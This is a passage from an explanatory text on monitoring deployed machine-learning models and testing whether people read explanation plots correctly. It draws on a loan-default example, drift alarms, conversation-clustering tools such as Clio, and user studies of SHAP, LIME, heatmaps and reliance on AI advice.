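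In Lafrance and colleagues' simulation, at least one of the 22 inputs crossed the alarm level in 14 of 21 rounds, although none of them had changed. Monitoring only a few inputs would have produced fewer false alarms. The researchers also weakened the relation between the outcome and each of the five most important inputs in turn, and precision stayed below 0.70 for long only when they did this to the most important one. Its average Shapley value was about six times that of the next input, so in this case importance was a good guide to which relation to monitor.

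Too many alarms can lead people to ignore them. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, respondents reported alert fatigue and trouble choosing alarm levels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practice, links the two problems because choices made during set-up determine whether later alarms are useful.

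### Looking into an alarm

*Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* (2020) presents DriftVis, a tool that helps an analyst judge a drift alarm. A line chart shows how far new data differ from old data, and a projection shows where the new cases fall. The tool limits how far old points move when new data arrive, so the projection stays recognisable. The analyst can select the new cases, train an additional model on them and check whether predictions improve.

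In a test, the tool's algorithm detected about 98 of 99 artificial changes in the data's average within one window. For changes in the data's spread, it detected about 78 in time and 15 late, and missed about 7. These figures don't measure how well people using the display detect changes.

A weather expert also tried DriftVis on old records from a US air base, starting with a model trained on the summer of 1949. In mid-September, the drift measure rose and the map showed cooler days at the edge of the existing data, so she added a model trained on them. A rise the following April was a false alarm. The trial shows that an expert can use the display, but the main change was the arrival of autumn, which she already expected. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) still lists displays that help people notice when a model is getting worse as a research topic.

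### Labels that arrive late or never

The lender can chart accuracy directly once labels arrive, but with a delay. Lafrance and colleagues set an alarm for a drop of more than five percentage points in precision. It first went off after about ten days when labels were immediate, and after about 17 days when they were a week late. When labels were a month late, it never went off, partly because the simulation covered only about five weeks.

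The lender doesn't have to wait twelve months for a first sign. It can compare loans at the same age, for example by plotting the share of each month's loans that default within three months. If this rises from 3% for January's loans to 5% for April's, something has changed, and the lender will know by July. Comparing the share of each month's loans that have defaulted so far would be misleading, because January's loans have had longer to default.

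Declined applicants never get a label. If the lender had declined everyone with a score of 0.1 or more, it would have approved 7,600 of the original 10,000 applicants, and 70 would have defaulted. A chart of labelled cases would show an error rate of 0.9%. The real error rate would be 15.4%, because 1,470 of the declined applicants would have repaid. If the lender then lowered the cut-off, the chart would probably improve even though the model had not changed.

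One remedy is to approve a random 5% of the applicants the lender would otherwise decline and count each of them as 20 people. This would lead to about 120 loans and 46 defaults. At the earlier costs of £5,000 per default and £500 per lost customer, the experiment would cost about £196,000. Limiting it to applicants with scores between 0.1 and 0.3 would reduce the cost to about £16,000, but the lender would learn nothing about applicants with higher scores.

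*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) corrects for missing labels and a change in applicants together. On intensive-care records, its method estimated a model's error more accurately than methods that corrected for only one of the two. The method assumes that the recorded features explain who gets a label. If loan officers approved some applicants for making a good impression in an interview but didn't record that impression, the estimate could still be biased.

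### From topic rivers to clusters of conversations

For text, analysts often chart what people write about over time. ThemeRiver, an early display, draws each theme as a band whose width shows how much text is about it at each point in time. According to Yuan and colleagues, TIARA added topics that a statistical model infers from words that tend to occur together. TextFlow then showed topics splitting and merging, and TopicStream added new documents as they arrived.

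Current tools use language models to label the text. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system for studying conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, without having staff read them. Claude extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic. The system groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group. The system then arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can explore. In a sample of one million conversations, web and mobile app development made up over 10%.

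In August 2026, Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights. That year the company also let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

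Clusters are a poor basis for charting changes over time. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. If the lender clusters its letters separately each month, a topic may seem to appear or split only because the program ran again. Cluster titles can also be exaggerated, such as "uncritical sycophancy" for agreement with a user. The appendix recommends measuring shares with fixed categories and using clusters to explore what each category contains.

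Even if the categories stay fixed, the model that assigns them may change. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendations, warns that a supplier can replace a judge model without notice. MOSS therefore records the judge's identity and average scores at every run and compares them with earlier runs. The lender could also have the judge relabel the same 200 old letters each month, since any change in those labels would come from the judge rather than the applicants.

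Charts should show counts as well as shares, because a category's share can fall while its count rises. For example, if letters about fraud go from 200 out of 2,000 to 240 out of 4,000, their share falls from 10% to 6%.

### What a change in topics means

A shift in topics may come from new users, just as a change in the share of defaults may come from new applicants. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The study followed about 12,000 people and found that individuals changed little. The overall trends came mainly from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones.

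*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found more change within individuals, whose topics became steadily more diverse. Both results could hold if people try new topics while still using the chatbot mostly as before. The studies also covered different people and products, which could explain the difference.

Automated traffic can distort a chart too. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) charts topics in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and shows one category rising from 34% in January 2025 to 60% in June. Hicke and Tomlinson found that sudden spikes in the later part of WildChat came from many prompts with identical templates, and they excluded conversations from September 2024 onwards. They did not examine the Australian conversations separately, so it is unclear whether templated prompts affected that trend.

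Outsiders can rarely check the charts that AI companies publish. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes a researcher who says that no independent source can corroborate them. That researcher co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real conversations to help fill this gap.

The best evidence that topic displays reveal real problems comes from individual cases. Using Clio, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules even though no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio's ratings of which clusters were concerning also correlated at 0.71 with those of Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. This correlation measures agreement between two automated systems, and neither it nor the spam case shows how many problems both systems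 missed.

*Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool for finding unexpected behaviour in AI agents. It uses a more informative measure, the number of actions a person has to examine before finding a known problem. The lender could adapt this by adding 40 copies of one template to a past month's 2,000 letters and counting how many clusters an analyst opens before noticing them. Repeating the test with a plain list of letters in random order would show whether the display helps.

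## Testing whether people read the displays correctly

The loan officers and managers who will use these displays may not know, as the lender's analyst does, that a waterfall plot may show log-odds and that a t-SNE map exaggerates clusters. Asking them whether a plot is clear is a poor way to find out, because people can misread a plot and still feel sure they understood it.

### How researchers usually evaluate visual tools

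Most papers on visual tools for machine learning rely on demonstrations and opinions. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) closely examined 52 such papers. All 52 contained a case study, in which an expert or an imagined user works through an example and reaches some insight. About 65% also collected users' opinions, but only eight (15%) measured how well people performed with the tool. Nineteen reported how the model changed after someone acted on an insight.

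A case study shows that a tool can help at least once, but not how often it helps, because authors usually present one to three examples and seldom report how long they searched for them. In several papers, the experts who evaluated a tool had also helped to design it. Many papers used well-known datasets, so a tool could appear to succeed by displaying patterns that researchers already knew. The lender therefore can't assume that such a tool will work on its own data for people who didn't help build it.

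Subramonyam and Hullman selected papers about improving models and left out those about trust and fairness, so their percentages don't describe the whole field. They recommend that authors report how long users took to learn a tool, what confused them, where they failed, and how the model performed before and after any change.

### Planted faults that data scientists missed

A stricter test is to hide known faults in the data and count how many people find them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) did this in *Interpreting Interpretability* with eleven data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a dataset, a trained model, a set of plots and a printed tutorial, then answered ten questions. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants had a generalized additive model with its curves, and five had SHAP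 plots of a gradient-boosting model that was about as accurate.

The researchers had interviewed six other data scientists about problems they met at work, and built six of the questions around those problems.

| Problem | How it appeared in the study | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age set to the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question on whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
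| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Two columns that both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug from | A request to improve the model using explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems. They rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

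The average makes the plots look more useful than they were, because participants could spot two of the problems without them. They could doubt that a model from 1994 would work today, and they could recognise the request in the last problem as unrealistic. On the other four problems, the eleven participants had 44 chances to find a problem and succeeded 11 times, or 25%. Kaur and colleagues also scored generously, counting any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests as a find.

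The false ages produced a sharp spike at 38 in the plots. One participant noticed it, couldn't explain it, and decided it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it. Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and wrote, "All's good!" But the test used the same faulty data as the model, so its agreement with SHAP showed only that the model had learned what was in the data.

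Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One became sceptical after failing to fully understand how SHAP calculated its scores. The same person objected that axis ranges differed between plots, and asked whether reading a force plot required "some sort of calipers". Every group in the study had plots, so it can't show whether the plots helped people find faults or distracted them.

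### Plots with the wrong names

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. About half saw the normal plots, and the other half saw plots on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important.

People who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had taken in some of what the plots showed. But they rated the explanations as equally reasonable, expressed no more suspicion, and considered the model just as ready to deploy. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

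Some participants based that rating on the model's accuracy figures or on their own experience. Someone who judges a model this way can ignore its explanations, so being willing to deploy it doesn't prove they misread the plots. With only about 50 people for each combination of tool and naming, the survey could also have missed a small difference. Even so, a plot that makes a model look absurd should have prompted more people to object.

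Users of the readable model did better than SHAP users on four questions with definite answers, such as which input ranked third, and found the work less demanding. Among people who saw the rearranged names, those using the readable model also had less confidence in the model than those using SHAP. These results support the case for readable models, but the two tools draw their plots differently, so part of the advantage may come from the plot design.

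Picking out the third-longest bar is easier than knowing what its length means. Kaur and colleagues asked participants to describe the axes of the plots. In every plot, one axis showed a score. Their table combines the results for users of both tools.

| What the plot explained | Accurate description of the score | Partly accurate | Only repeated the axis title | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
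| The effect of one input | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| The importance of all inputs | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

Many of those who were wrong mistook the score for the correct answer or the model's prediction. All of these people had experience with machine learning and access to a tutorial, so the lender should expect its loan officers to need more help.

### How well people read different attribution plots

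*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared six displays of one loan model. Most of the 438 participants were not experts, and each saw one type of display in seven scenarios. They answered questions about whether the model would approve the loan, which input mattered most, and which inputs pushed the model towards yes or no.

| Display | Average score |
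|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 |
| Coloured table of contributions (ELI5) | 36.3 |
| Individual curves, one for each input | 23.9 |
| If-then rules (Anchors) | 23.0 |

The researchers gave every display the same contributions and the same order of inputs where they could, so the scores compare ways of drawing an explanation rather than the methods behind them. The four displays that state each input's contribution scored much higher than the two that don't, but most of the questions were about contributions. If the researchers had asked what would happen if the applicant worked longer hours, the curves would probably have scored highest, because the displays of contributions don't show this.

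The loan model favoured men, and people who understood it better trusted it slightly less (correlation −0.28), apparently because they noticed the bias. Therefore, if a display raises people's trust in a model, they have not necessarily read the display well.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested LIME and SHAP on 46 people with experience in data science. The model sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. In a trial run, people interpreted the plots using what they already believed about inputs such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the inputs F1 to F5.

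Participants studied explanations of three low-priced homes, then answered questions about two new ones. The model's confidence was high for the first and lower for the second. SHAP users' average score fell from 8.18 on the first home to 5.55 on the second, while LIME users' scores hardly changed. This matters to the lender because officers are most likely to study explanations for applicants close to the cut-off.

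The size of the bars also misled people. SHAP scaled each plot to its own values, so a plot in which every input had a small effect still had long bars. Some participants concluded that an input mattered more for one home than for another when the opposite was true. The lender can avoid this by drawing every applicant's plot on the same scale, although some bars will then be very short.

In a harder task, participants had to predict the model's output for two homes that it had misclassified. They were right in 35 of 92 attempts, or 38%, where guessing among three classes would give 33%. After seeing explanations of other misclassified homes and of counterfactuals, they tried again and were right in 54 attempts, or 59%. The extra examples probably helped, but both rounds used the same two homes, so some of the gain may come from a second try.

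### Predicting what the model will do

Forward simulation is a harder test than reading values off a plot. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used it in experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, about 1,000 people saw a model that priced New York apartments from either two or eight inputs. The screen either showed the inputs' weights or hid them. People guessed what price the model would give each apartment before the screen showed it. Each apartment got the same price from every version of the model, so only the presentation differed. The table shows the average error of the guesses.

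| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight inputs | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Anyone who could see the weights could have calculated the exact price. People who saw them got closer to it than people who didn't when the model had two inputs, but did worse when it had eight. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, produced the same pattern. A model can therefore be readable in principle but have too many inputs for people to follow.

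Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing one large mistake. The model set far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, because it gave bathrooms a large weight. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights gave estimates closer to this price than people who didn't. In a later experiment, the difference disappeared when people saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment.

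### How accurate an explanation has to be

People may also fail to predict what a model will do because its explanation is partly wrong. With a real model, nobody knows exactly how accurate an explanation is. So in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented a simple AI whose rule they knew. It sorted curves into two classes by whether a short stretch of each contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heatmap to find the right stretch.

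The researchers controlled the heatmap's accuracy by moving it sideways. In the fully correct version, it covered the whole stretch. In the others, it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch and some of the curve beside it. Each of the 200 participants saw only one version. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more, with a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly.

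| Correctness of the heatmap | Predictions right | People who named the rule | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not reported |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance, but it could also be larger than ten percentage points. The two heatmaps below 85% led to clearly worse predictions than the fully correct one, with little difference between the two. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which a heatmap stops helping. A steady decline fits the results about as well, because people who saw the 70% version were already close to guessing, so a worse heatmap could hardly lower their accuracy.

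The averages don't show how sharply divided the scores were among people who saw the fully correct heatmap. Of those 51 people, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Luck can't explain the high scores, since someone who guesses gets 16 or more right less than 1% of the time. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right, and scores varied only a little more than they would if everyone had guessed.

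Even good predictors often couldn't explain the rule. Of the 23 good predictors, only 12 mentioned the peaks or valleys. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, because an abstract curve is hard to describe. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, not the curve underneath.

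Real heatmaps go wrong in less orderly ways than a sideways shift, so the lender can't use 85% as a safe level for its payslip model. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the 55% version was useless or misled people. Most importantly, a correct heatmap was not enough for about half of the people who saw one, even with a very simple rule. This result adds to the evidence from image heatmaps, where high scores on deletion tests didn't predict which methods helped people.

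### Feeling sure and being right

In the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps, well over a third of people agreed that they understood the AI, although they could barely predict it. Among people with the fully correct heatmap, self-ratings correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy, between 0.28 and 0.43 depending on the question. In the other groups, most correlations were near zero. Self-ratings were therefore least informative when the explanation was wrong, which is when the lender would most need a warning.

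Other studies found a stronger link. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people's confidence in their understanding correlated at 0.49 with how accurately they read the plots. They only had to find values on a plot in front of them, and people may be better at judging whether they can do this than whether they understand a model. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, the correlation between how well people felt they understood and how well they did on a test of understanding was 0.33.

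Jalali and colleagues found that SHAP users' confidence matched their scores but LIME users' did not. Among LIME users, the median comprehension score was 14 for those with average confidence and 10 for the most confident. The researchers also asked 20 participants which of the two low-priced homes had been harder, and 15 chose the first. One of the 15 said the plots had become clear by the second. They report that none of the 15 answered the questions about the second home correctly, which probably means that none got every question right, since average scores on that home were well above zero.

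In a related effect, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites research that applies this idea to explanations of single predictions, which can lead people to overestimate how well they understand the whole model. The students in Johnson and colleagues' study had a similar problem when they described groups of misclassified photographs. Descriptions that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be correct.

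Many studies still rely on ratings. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested explanation tools in DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. Ten novices and ten experts produced and analysed partial dependence, permutation importance and SHAP plots. At least 80% completed each task, and most rated the explanations as useful and accurate. Novices tended to be more positive than experts. This is good evidence that people can operate the program. But the study can't show that the plots improved anyone's understanding, because it had no group without explanations and didn't ask participants to predict the model's output for a new case.

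In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people viewed explanation charts with and without text written by a language model. The text raised their ratings of their own understanding by about 0.35 points and their trust by about 0.26. Fluent text could have this effect whether or not it is accurate. A test of this would need to include plausible but wrong text and ask people questions with known answers.

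### A test for the lender's own display

Suppose the lender wants to give waterfall plots to its loan officers and has 150 officers available for a test. It first writes down what an officer should be able to do after using the plots, such as predict which applicants the model will flag at a cut-off of 0.5. It also decides how large an improvement would justify using the plots. Deciding this beforehand prevents anyone from choosing the most flattering measure later.

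The lender randomly assigns the officers to three groups of 50, and all of them study 20 past applications with the model's scores. The first group gets nothing else, the second also gets the correct plots, and the third also gets plots with the input names swapped, as in Kaur and colleagues' survey. If the swapped plots help as much as the correct ones, the officers aren't using what the plots contain. The lender should explain the swap to the third group afterwards and keep the false plots away from real decisions.

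Every officer then sees 20 new applications and predicts whether the model will flag each one. The applications come without plots, because a waterfall plot would reveal the score. Half should be applications the model flags. In an ordinary sample it flags only 9%, so an officer who always answered "not flagged" would be right 91% of the time. Some applicants should be close to the cut-off, where SHAP users had more trouble. Others should be people the model got wrong, because otherwise an experienced officer could score well by predicting who would default, without understanding the model.

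After each prediction, the officer states how likely it is to be right, from 50% to 100%. The lender keeps these figures separate from accuracy. At the end, officers explain in one sentence what the length of a bar means.

In a further task, officers look for planted faults. The lender makes copies of its data, each with one known fault, and trains a model on each copy. In one copy, it might set income to the average for 10% of the borrowers who defaulted. Officers review results from four faulty models and four sound ones, and say whether anything needs checking. The sound models are necessary because an officer who flagged every model would catch every fault. The third group skips this task, since swapped names would make even a sound model look faulty.

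The results might look like this:

| Group | Predictions right | Average stated confidence | Faulty models questioned | Sound models questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plots | 60% | 66% | 15% | 10% |
| Correct plots | 69% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Plots with swapped names | 58% | 79% | not tested | not tested |

Correct plots improved predictions by nine percentage points. If officers' scores within each group have a standard deviation of 18 points, the 95% confidence interval for this improvement is about 2 to 16 points. If each group had only 20 officers, the test would probably miss an improvement smaller than about 11 points.

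The plots raised confidence about as much when they were false as when they were correct. Officers were overconfident by 6 points without plots, 11 with correct plots and 21 with false ones. Officers with plots questioned more of the models with planted faults, but they also questioned three times as many sound ones, so most of the apparent gain in catching faults came from greater suspicion of models in general.

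The written answers may show why officers misread the plots. If many thought a bar's length was a probability, the lender could redraw the plots in percentage points and put them all on one scale. It should then test the new version on officers who haven't seen the old one, because those who have will do better the second time anyway.

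## Whether explanations lead to better decisions

Accurate plots may help loan officers predict which applicants the model will flag, but the officers won't necessarily choose better borrowers. An officer might know exactly how much two missed payments added to an applicant's score and still not know whether the applicant will repay. Understanding the model improves a decision only if it helps the officer tell when the model is wrong.

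Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish overreliance from the opposite mistake, underreliance, which is rejecting a right prediction. For a yes-or-no decision, both affect the officers' accuracy:

accuracy = *a* × (share of right predictions accepted) + (1 − *a*) × (share of wrong predictions rejected)

Here *a* is the model's own accuracy, which is 0.93 for the lender. Suppose one group of officers sees only the model's prediction, and another also sees a waterfall plot.

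| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 95% | 70% | 90.5% |
| Prediction with plot | 98% | 80% | 92.5% |
| Model without officers | 100% | 100% | 93.0% |

The plots raise officers' accuracy by about two percentage points, although officers also accept more of the model's mistakes. Anything that makes people agree more often with an accurate model can have this effect, so a study should report how often people accept the model's correct answers and how often they accept its mistakes, as well as their accuracy.

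To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who see the same prediction alone. If the comparison group had no model, the measured effect would also include whatever the prediction contributed.

### The average gain in 27 articles

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made both comparisons in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It covers 33 experiments from 27 articles. Haag measured each effect as a standardised difference:

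difference = (average accuracy of one group − average accuracy of the other) / standard deviation of people's accuracy

All rows below except the first compare AI with explanations to AI without them.

| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
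| Only feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Only similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Only counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If the officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, AI with explanations would raise it by about 5.2 points over no AI, but by only 0.9 points over AI alone, so most of the benefit comes from the prediction. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to reliably detect a difference that small (0.09 standard deviations). Typical studies are smaller, so when one finds no effect, it can't rule out an effect of this size.

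Even the average gain of 0.09 from explanations may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based partly on how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they might have reported results selectively. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. In the comparison with no AI, by contrast, the low-risk studies had the larger effect.

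The differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.49). Some types may still work better than others, because the intervals for examples and counterfactuals include both a modest benefit and a modest harm.

In the comparison with AI alone, about half of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so 0.09 is an average of situations in which explanations helped more, less or not at all. When Haag removed the five most unusual of 68 results, that share fell from 50% to 15% and the average barely changed. But removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, so explanations may still help or harm a good deal in some settings.

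Haag included only classification tasks, in which each decision is right or wrong. The average doesn't cover officers setting interest rates or ranking applicants. It also leaves out speed, so a plot that let officers reach equally good decisions in half the time would count as no improvement. Because some of the groups given AI without explanations also saw the model's confidence, the comparison may understate what explanations add to a prediction alone.

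Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results in 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. An explanation or other aid helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results are a weak guide to what experienced officers would do.

### Explanations that make every answer more convincing

The average gain may be small partly because people take an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. They then accept its right and wrong answers more often, whatever the explanation contains.

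*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from an invented language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting details, some with three links to sources, and some with both. Unlike a Shapley value or a heatmap, the paragraph gave reasons to believe the answer, not a description of what drove the model's output.

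| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer with explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer with sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer with both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants often accepted Theta's wrong answers, partly because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Theta's mistakes therefore often matched what participants already believed.

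Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When no sources were given, people rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so they could not tell good justifications from bad ones by reading them.

Sources alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although people opened a link in only about a quarter of the tasks that included links. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because the sources contradicted it. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, so irrelevant or invented sources might not have the same benefit.

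People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not introduced the contradictions deliberately, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

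Which display gives the highest accuracy depends on how often the model is right. When Theta was right half the time, people were right 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 69.2% of the time with sources and 72.1% with explanations. A company that tested only overall accuracy would then choose explanations, even though they made people accept more of the model's mistakes.

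### Making mistakes cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that another reason explanations often fail is that people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the benefit of getting the answer right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the prediction without checking it.

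In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In a pilot, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so accepting every suggestion would not have improved their results. Some versions showed the AI's proposed path as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong.

In the first experiment, the line made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, because following the line was much easier than solving the maze.

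A second experiment presented the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". Overreliance was higher with the list than with the line, and no different from overreliance with no explanation. So, unlike Theta's fluent paragraphs, the directions did not make people more trusting.

In another version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw this version, and the blue line requires software that can detect illegal moves. Software that could detect the lender's wrong predictions could correct them without an officer's help.

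People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. An officer has more at stake but also has a queue of applications to get through, so the experiment can't show how much effort they would put into checking.

The maze results suggest which of the lender's displays might help. An officer can see at a glance when a document model has drawn its box around the wrong figure on a payslip. A waterfall plot is harder to check. It might attribute much of an applicant's score to existing debts, but the application form doesn't show how much those debts should have counted.

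The lender could also force officers to think before they see the model's output. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct predictions. Participants performed best in the versions they liked and trusted least, so a survey of officers' preferences could lead the lender to choose the wrong design.

### Clinicians with a biased model

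Even experts may find a model's mistakes hard to notice when they have a heatmap. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and co-authors with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians used written case descriptions and chest X-rays to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure.

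Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six, but the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three, for example by making it predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
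|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heatmaps recovered about two of those points. The 95% interval for this recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the loss.

When the biased model used age to predict pneumonia, the heatmaps did hint at this by highlighting the patient's bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. A clinician still had to notice this, realize that the prediction relied on something irrelevant, and disregard the prediction. In the maze, by contrast, a line through a wall was enough to show that the suggestion was wrong.

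The clinicians worked from case descriptions. On a ward, they could order another test or ask a colleague, which might reduce the harm from a biased model, but they would also have less time to study a heatmap when the ward is busy.

Another medical experiment found little extra benefit from heatmaps with an ordinary model. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the model's predictions, and then with SmoothGrad heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heatmaps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the heatmaps came last, some of that 0.8-point gain could be due to practice or to seeing the scans again.

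### Learning when the model is wrong

In most experiments, people never find out whether their decisions were right, so they have little chance to learn which explanations go with mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors. The typical study had one session, 30 decisions and no practice round. Only ten had a condition in which people learned the correct answers.

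Berger and colleagues used a stricter comparison than Haag, measuring people with AI against the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. With explanations but no feedback, the standardised difference was −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48).

The negative figure is consistent with Haag's small gain. In the lender's example, officers with plots did better than officers without them but slightly worse than the model alone.

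The positive figure is less certain because its interval includes zero and it comes from only 24 of the 370 results. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons, such as easier tasks. Feedback did not make a clear difference in studies without explanations. This fits the idea that people need both explanations and feedback, but an experiment would have to confirm it.

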